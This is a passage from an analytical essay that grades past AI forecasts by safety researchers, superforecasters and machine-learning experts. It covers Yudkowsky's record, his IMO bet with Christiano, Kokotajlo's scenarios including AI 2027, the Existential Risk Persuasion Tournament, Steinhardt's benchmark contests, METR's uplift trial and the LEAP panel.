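But Hanson also misjudged Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which he praised and which now looks like a dead end. The blogger Gwern, replying to Garfinkel, argued that Yudkowsky had a better idea of what AI systems would be like. A programmer can write the core design of a modern language model in a few dozen lines of code, and the same design works for many subjects, whereas Hanson had expected specialists to build a separate tool for each. Christiano thought that Hanson's expectation of gradual progress had held up better than Yudkowsky's view, but that Hanson's timelines looked bad. Nobody can yet judge the most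 dramatic part of Yudkowsky's prediction, about what happens once an AI can improve itself without human help.

Garfinkel's remaining examples are about the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments for catastrophe and his willingness to admit mistakes. They aren't forecasts of AI progress, and Garfinkel later said he might drop one of them. He said he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the examples that came to mind. He then realised that he couldn't defend the general claim. One commenter pointed out that the two clear failures both come from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

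Yudkowsky's defenders mostly credited him with taking human-level AI seriously around 2000, when few people thought it deserved serious attention. The safety researcher Richard Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, arguing that people with clean records have mostly made no big claims. Another commenter considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about general AI between about 2004 and 2014, but conceded that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was probably slightly better. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent AI need not be motivated to act morally, which is now a basic premise of AI safety.

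Yudkowsky's judgement in 2001 that general AI would matter has held up well, but it is hard to separate from his failed dates, because it rested partly on his expectation of superhuman AI by 2010. He also gave no probability for it, and he has mostly avoided giving dates since then. He once called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

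Yudkowsky gave one probability that can now be scored. In November 2021, he and Christiano were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

Christiano (2022) set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano said 8%, having raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. They staked what Christiano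 called epistemic credit, not money.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google had officially entered and that the organisers certified its result. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems and announced the score itself. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both models scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

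The deadline had caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. In the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to exist before the contest. The result also met that condition, and he agreed that the question should resolve as "yes".

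So Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result supports him only weakly. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

An observer who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, up from 50% to 67%. This is one "bit" of evidence, as much as correctly calling one coin toss. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 / 0.84). Yudkowsky would need about seven 2-to-1 results in a row, on unrelated questions, to get past 100 to 1.

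Even an update of 2 to 1 may be too large. It would be justified only if the two probabilities represented each man's whole view of AI, but Christiano described his as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. When a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to barely update.

Both forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's Brier score was (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Other people did better at the time. One commenter gave 30%, and another reported finding the prediction market at 58% and betting it down to 40%. A third thought that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano doubted that academics in AI would have. Nobody checked, but both safety researchers may have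 forecast this less accurately than the people who build these systems.

The forecast about the hardest problem turned out better for Christiano. He had defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with exceptions for certain combinations of subjects, and neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. An exception applied in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year after days of computing, but did not solve problem 3.

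Luck in the choice of problems also affected the gold medal. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the 2025 contest had one very hard problem and five that were easy or of medium difficulty, so a model could win gold without doing anything very new. It points out that a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad that May. Christiano had anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that, with four chances, one of the contests would quite likely suit a machine. He therefore considered a gold medal twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem.

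He had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. A silver medal, which he considered much more likely, would not have changed his mind. Few forecasters commit themselves in advance like this, and doing so makes it harder to explain the result away afterwards.

A more basic limitation is that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected to predict the next few years by extending current trends, so results from those years can hardly show which of them is right about what comes later. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could also earn a lot of credit if it happened. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled before the point at which Yudkowsky thought the world would be about to end.

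### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a little-known safety researcher, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of AI's near future. He presented it as the most plausible detailed story he could write. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "he got it all right", but then lists three misses. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he had some stake in the verdict.

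| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: companies tune large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 2022: the main models handle images as well as text | Somewhat late. ChatGPT handled only text until 2023 |
| 2023: the hype is intense, and investors fund many apps that don't work yet | Right |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About right for models released by then, on outside estimates |
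| 2024: the hype begins to fade | Wrong. Investment kept rising |
| 2024: the US restricts chip exports to China | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2025: companies improve models by running them for longer before they answer | Right, and slightly early. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024 |
| 2026: capable AI assistants arrive, based on methods developed for Diplomacy | Half right. The assistants are here, but programming mattered far more than Diplomacy |
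| Throughout: AI-generated propaganda becomes a major force | Had not happened by 2025 |

This is a very good record for a five-year forecast. The prediction that companies would let models compute for longer is especially impressive, because it is about how AI would improve technically, and Cotra's much more elaborate 2020 model left it out. The prediction about chatbots is impressive too, since the machine-learning researchers in Grace's 2022 survey still thought several of ChatGPT's abilities were years away.

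His errors went in both directions. AI mastered Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected, while the propaganda and disillusionment he predicted came later or not at all. His forecasts were least accurate on politics and public opinion.

Still, a story is much more likely to be graded as correct than a list of probabilities. The prediction that "the hype is intense" would have been hard to mark wrong in any year since 2022. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of his predictions, so they have no Brier score, and a grader has to decide how much each one should count. A harsher grader could mark the prediction about assistants wrong, because their origin in game-playing was a large part of the story. It is also unclear how unusual his expectations were. A few people who followed language models closely in 2021 may have found much of the story unsurprising, though hardly any of them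 wrote down similar predictions.

### *AI 2027*

The success of that story led to a sequel, *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, left in 2024, and then founded the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI systems match the best human programmers by March 2027, take over AI research, and become far more intelligent than people by around the end of the year. When Kokotajlo and Lifland presented it, they noted that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so at least one author also had a strong forecasting record outside AI.

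The title of *AI 2027* suggests a firmer date than its authors believed in. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later still. Lifland also said that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives people something specific to examine.

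The team supported the dates with a separate forecast that modeled how quickly METR's time horizons would grow. In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, mainly criticizing the assumption that growth might be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

That assumption has dramatic consequences. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for *n* doublings is

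4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. Going from one hour to ten working years (about 20,000 hours, or 14.3 doublings) takes 64 months with a constant doubling time and 35 months with shrinking doubling times.

Titotal argued that no data supported this curve, and that several quite different curves fitted the same few points equally well. Titotal also found that the team had replaced a fitted forecast for one benchmark with its own judgement, and that a graph the team had shared on social media didn't match what the model typically produced.

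Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and later said the corrections might move their median significantly. They defended the rest, saying there is a reasonable argument that going from a one-year task to a ten-year task requires fewer new skills than going from an hour to ten hours. They had also given this kind of growth only a 45% chance, and said that without it the model would still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027. They maintained that theirs was the least bad model available and invited others to build a better one.

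Titotal was right that the model's dates depended heavily on its authors' judgements, which many readers would not have guessed from the equations and graphs. One reader said that the forecast still deserved some weight as the intuition of people with good records, but that this was quite different from extending an established trend. The critique doesn't show that the dates are wrong, though. METR's time horizons have since grown faster than they were growing in early 2025, and the authors had expected growth to speed up.

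The scenario's predictions for 2025 are a better test because its authors fixed them beforehand. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best published score at the end of the year was about 81%. By July 2026 the authors thought the overall pace was about 75% of what they had predicted.

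The scenario's superhuman programmers arrive 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, they would arrive after about 31 months, around November 2027. These dates are rough because progress in the scenario isn't steady. In the scenario, AI accelerates AI research, so a small shortfall early on could lead to a much larger delay.

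The weakest result concerned that acceleration. "Uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, was graded at only 17%. In a discussion at the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the figure was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had expected uplift to rise from 10% to 20% over the year, but it rose from 2% to 11.7%. It would have grown almost as much as they predicted, but measured from 10%, it would have made only 17% of the predicted increase.

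AI Futures Project blames its high starting estimate on the timing of a METR experiment, which was published three months after *AI 2027*. In the experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their work when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The timing is a fair excuse for the bad estimate but not for the confidence behind it, since AI Futures Project had no good measurement of uplift either way.

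Their financial forecasts were more accurate. According to Second Thoughts, the leading AI company's revenue was higher than the scenario predicted, and its valuation had roughly caught up with the prediction.

Progress at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace is a small miss for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published an unflattering result. The scenario's predictions for 2025 mostly extended current trends, so the more important test will be its most controversial claims, which are about 2027.

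### Researchers who expected slower progress

Some safety researchers made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) is an interview with a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley. Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to human-level AI, and about a 50% chance that something radically different would. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was slowing down and producing fewer big achievements than around 2012.

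His reasons sounded sensible in 2019. AI systems had poor memory, needed far more examples than people do, and could rarely apply what they had learned in one task to another. Neural networks were also the latest of several fashions in AI, including expert systems, so it would have been surprising if they had happened to be the right approach.

The claim about a slowdown was wrong. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and later that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction. His 10–20% can't be scored until somebody builds human-level AI, and even then people may disagree about what counts as a small variant. Researchers in 2019 would have recognised the ways companies now train models to reason, but these aren't trivial changes.

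Gleave underestimated how much extra computing power would help, but he came closest to the truth in a qualification, where he considered it "somewhat plausible" that existing algorithms would do a lot better with 10,000 times as much. By common estimates, GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computing power in 2023 as GPT-2 had in 2019. It did do a lot better, including on transfer between tasks, which Gleave had listed as an obstacle.

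A larger dispute concerns Open Philanthropy, whose expectations mattered more than one student's because it funded so much of the field. Cotra's biological anchors report had given it a median forecast of about 2050. Yudkowsky has since been scathing about people who believed that date. He says he told Cotra that neither of them knew when human-level AI would come, but that if he had to guess which way she was wrong, he would say her date was too late.

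Cotra soon moved her forecast earlier. But saying "too late" is much easier than predicting a date, since a coin toss would be right half the time. A critic of Yudkowsky also objected that he had implied dates himself. Yudkowsky has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI will end the world by 2030, and he once suggested on Twitter that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The critic took these to imply a median of about 2028 to 2030. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, the critic argued, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will look worse than Cotra's explicit one.

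Treating 2050 as Open Philanthropy's belief is also misleading, because the foundation took earlier dates seriously. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2036, and in 2020 Cotra put the chance by that year at about 18%. The foundation spent heavily on AI safety throughout, which would make little sense if it had ruled out early dates.

In 2020, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 18%. If it arrives by then, a forecaster who said 50% that year will gain credit over her by 50 to 18, or nearly 3 to 1. If it doesn't, she will gain by 82 to 50, or about 1.6 to 1. Current trends make arrival by 2036 look more likely than it did in 2020, and Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. But the dispute is unresolved, and it is too early to tell whether any forecasters were too confident of early dates.

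### Which forecasts people remember

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Gleave are not a random sample of safety researchers. They wrote their forecasts down, other people saved them, and in most cases someone later had a reason to bring them up. Garfinkel, for example, was looking for failed forecasts. Kokotajlo's story became famous because it came true, and a 2021 story predicting a decade of little AI progress would have had few readers by 2025.

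Picking out a forecast because it turned out to be right could make luck look like skill. If 100 people had each written a five-year story, and each story had a 2% chance of fitting events by accident, the chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *AI 2027* has been less accurate so far than "What 2026 Looks Like", but it is better evidence of Kokotajlo's ability because people were already paying attention to him when he published it, so it could not have been picked out afterwards for being right.

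Memory distorts the record of machine-learning researchers in the same way. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei recalls that Steinhardt, his doctoral adviser, asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's July 2025 score on the MATH benchmark. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By 2025 the leading models scored over 90%, and Wei was announcing a gold-medal result. He probably wouldn't have told this story if his forecast had been close, such as 85%.

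Collections that cover more people help somewhat. *2025 in AI predictions* grades dated predictions from many people, including Elon Musk and the sceptic Gary Marcus. It marks Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. But these collections can include only public predictions, and the people who make them are seldom the most cautious.

A fair sample would start with a list of people instead of a list of predictions. In 2021, someone could have put the same questions, with the same deadlines, to the staff of every safety organisation and an equal number of machine-learning researchers who had thought seriously about human-level AI. The survey would also have had to record refusals and compare everyone's answers with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend. Forty people answering twenty questions each would be better evidence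 than all the anecdotes about Yudkowsky.

A test of forecasting accuracy would need questions about more than benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but a forecaster can expect one without the other. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, disagree about timelines partly because they disagree about how much benchmarks mean. They could score equally well on a test with only benchmark questions, and it wouldn't address their main disagreement.

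## What happens when different groups forecast the same questions?

Since 2021, several contests have put the same questions about AI to different groups of forecasters. The organisers fixed the questions and deadlines in advance and kept the forecasts, so nobody could pick out a lucky one afterwards. But no organiser set out to compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers, so what we can learn about them from the results depends on who took part.

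### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people forecast, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast in four stages. The institute rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy, but few changed their minds.

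Most of the 172 questions were about the distant future, but 38 now have answers. Four of these were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
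| 2024 score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| 2024 score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. If the questions were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the four ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They clearly weren't independent, because all four results came from rapid progress in language models. If the four outcomes amounted to a single surprise, the evidence would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

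The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is about half of the 16% that Yudkowsky gave in his bet with Christiano, and close to Christiano's 8%, even though most of the experts presumably had less of their reputation at stake than either man did.

The experts' lead did not extend beyond AI. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

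The questions about climate technology suggest that the AI experts may have done well because they were optimistic about a technology that happened to improve quickly. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, perhaps because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it.

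This explanation can't be complete, since the AI experts also underestimated progress. But because AI beat expectations on all four questions, the results can't distinguish knowledge of AI from a general expectation of fast progress. Someone who knew nothing about language models but expected every technology to advance quickly would also have beaten the superforecasters on these questions.

### Who were the AI experts?

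The institute's published tournament results put all the AI experts in one group, so the number of safety researchers among them is unknown. The results would be strong evidence about safety researchers if most of the experts worked on safety, but much weaker evidence if most of them built AI systems.

The institute was looking for experts on threats to humanity's survival, a description that fits safety researchers better than people who improve image recognition. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, about 42% of the experts (about 37 of 89) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the figure covers experts on every subject, and a person can attend a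 meetup without working on AI safety.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a participant who didn't notice anyone with substantial machine-learning expertise. He met only some of the other participants, so he may have missed some who had it. Still, the tournament's AI experts were probably closer to the safety community than to the researchers in Grace's surveys.

Dropouts may have made the group even less typical. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Several participants complained about the workload, and one remembered spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics.

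If the AI experts included both worried and unworried people, the two groups could also have made very different forecasts, and we couldn't tell from the combined one. An average of about 21% for the MATH result could come from two groups that both said 21%, or from equally large groups that said 35% and 8%. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that people who follow AI closely, many of them probably worried about it, beat generalists at predicting benchmark scores. But it isn't evidence about whether the worried ones did better than the rest.

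### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Steinhardt had started a smaller experiment a year earlier, in August 2021. His research group at Berkeley paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, or about $20 per person for each question.

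| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness (recognising images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that forecasters thought 90% likely. The large error on MATH depended on a coincidence. Google published the winning system, Minerva, on the day of the deadline, and the previous best score was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been wrong about how suddenly scores could rise, but this error would not have appeared in the results for another year.

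Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. In 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score above 50% by 2025, which surprised him because he thought the problems would stay hard for AI. He also thought the typical machine-learning researcher expected slower progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what AI could do.

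This was a reasonable guess, but no one had recorded the researchers' forecasts in advance. The forecast that Alexander Wei later recalled does fit the guess, since his 30% for July 2025 was well below the Hypermind forecasters' 52% for June 2025.

People with more experience of forecasting AI also made poor predictions. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave roughly a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, but AI reached that score four years early. Lifland had also posted forecasts for the contest, and called his MATH prediction "quite poor".

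In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following June, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with those of other groups. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above it. The combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

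Steinhardt also wanted to include the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, but they had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. He therefore used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the 2024 results. Metaculus users gave the MMLU score a 50% chance of exceeding a level that superforecasters had thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding, and a 30% chance of exceeding the AI experts' equivalent level. On MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts, the superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters.

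Steinhardt had relied on a forecast instead of results, but the institute's later scoring supported his conclusion about the AI experts and superforecasters. Part of the superforecasters' early error may have come from missing news that the AI experts had heard in time. Before revising their MATH forecasts, the superforecasters gave a score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance, apparently because they didn't know that Minerva had already scored 50%. Some of the tournament's participants had read Steinhardt's blog, including one who cited his first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress, so the groups were not fully independent of him.

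Steinhardt's success isn't clear evidence for either group, because he works on both safety and machine learning. His written reasoning shows more about what kind of knowledge helped. For MMLU, he expected most of the improvement to come from larger general-purpose models, and it did. For MATH, he listed several possible improvements and roughly estimated the size of each. Most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

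This is the sort of detailed knowledge that capabilities researchers are supposed to have, and Steinhardt forecast well with it. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, but crowds have an advantage over individuals. In the institute's tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. The comparison between Steinhardt and Metaculus also covered only two numbers.

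The contests changed Steinhardt's mind about AI experts. From informal conversations, he had thought they underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did, but experts who wrote down probabilities for a small reward did fairly well. He suspected that this was partly because they put in more effort, and that experts who register forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

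Steinhardt's results do not show that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes them that way. Steinhardt compared different people in the two years, and the second year's experts came from a tournament that may have included few machine-learning researchers. The review recommends tracking the calibration of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. It would be useful to track safety researchers as well.

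### Forecasts that were too optimistic

AI progress is sometimes slower than people expect. In Steinhardt's contest, this happened on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured robustness to small image changes chosen to fool the program. Progress fell short of the forecast by less than four percentage points. A forecaster who had learned to predict faster progress on every benchmark would have done worse on this one. Steinhardt found the result worrying because AI was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming reliable.

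People who forecast AI in public underestimated progress on the well-known language benchmarks of 2022, but older forecasts on Metaculus may have overestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was.

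Experts were most clearly too optimistic about a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. In early 2025 METR had 16 programmers do real tasks on large software projects they already knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Before the results were known, METR asked machine-learning experts and economists how much the tools would help. The machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut in the time needed, the economists predicted 39%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%.

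Machine-learning experts expected AI to cut a 100-minute programming job to 62 minutes, but with AI it took about 119. Despite knowing how the models work, they forecast no better than economists, and both groups were less accurate than the programmers, who knew their own projects. Even the programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

METR's trial was small and tested AI tools in an unusually hard case, because the programmers knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help. The result also dated quickly, as METR reported in early 2026 that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, though with a wide margin of error. METR thought its new estimate of the speed-up was probably too low, since many programmers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment.

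The trial had no separate group of safety researchers, but *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Safety researchers and machine-learning experts may both make this mistake, because they follow benchmarks closely and few of them study how people work.

### A survey of people with short timelines

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a contest that comes closer to testing the views common among safety researchers. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. They found the contest mostly through the website's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of it having extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, above 10%. Most said they had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

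Epoch AI published the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
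| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. About 81% of these ranges did so across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The median revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, even though this group expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

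The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high. These errors offset each other, giving a combined median of 40%.

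The respondents did worse on questions about danger. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the AI Digest asked whether certain ratings would rise during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Surprisingly for a group so worried about catastrophe, many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

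Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with later dates forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The group with earlier dates showed no greater skill at forecasting the year ahead, though they may be right about high-level machine intelligence for other reasons.

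The AI Digest survey shows that people with views common in the safety community can forecast benchmarks well. Cotra, one of them, came third of the 421 participants. But the survey had no comparable group of machine-learning researchers without those views, so it can't show whether such researchers would have done worse.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly sends new questions to several hundred experts, to superforecasters and to members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Safety researchers have no category of their own, so someone who studies the dangers of language models could be counted as a computer scientist, an industry employee or a policy researcher, depending on their employer.

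Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of these professions. If that holds, their accuracy scores won't differ much either, because similar forecasts get similar scores. The professions may agree because they read the same news, or because each contains both enthusiasts and sceptics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Individual experts therefore differ a lot in ways that their profession doesn't explain.

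The typical expert on the panel expects much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and probably underestimates it. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That forecast looks cautious given the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

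One of the panel's questions already allows a rough comparison between groups. The institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test in which AI systems and people forecast the same events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters expected this in 2028, the experts in 2030 and the public in 2033. By May 2026, three months after the survey came out, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on questions generated from economic and other data. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi later ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

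The question may still be open, because drawing level does not count as winning. But all three dates now look too late, the superforecasters' by the least. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters were further off than experts on every AI question. The subject may explain the reversal. Superforecasters know better than most how much of forecasting is routine work, such as looking up how often something has happened before, and they could probably see that a language model would be good at it.

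The groups' views on human-level AI have also moved closer together. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it existed, while AI experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two sets of experts were different people, which may explain part of the change.

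LEAP's answers also need careful reading because the institute sometimes asks panelists to predict how the panel will later vote on whether a scenario has come true. It does this to avoid arguments over vague scenarios. The institute initially described the answers to one such question as the probability of the scenario. Critics objected, and titotal, the blogger who had criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, explained the mistake in detail. Somebody who expects a quarter of the panel to vote for "rapid progress" may think rapid progress is almost impossible and that those voters will be wrong. The institute corrected its report.

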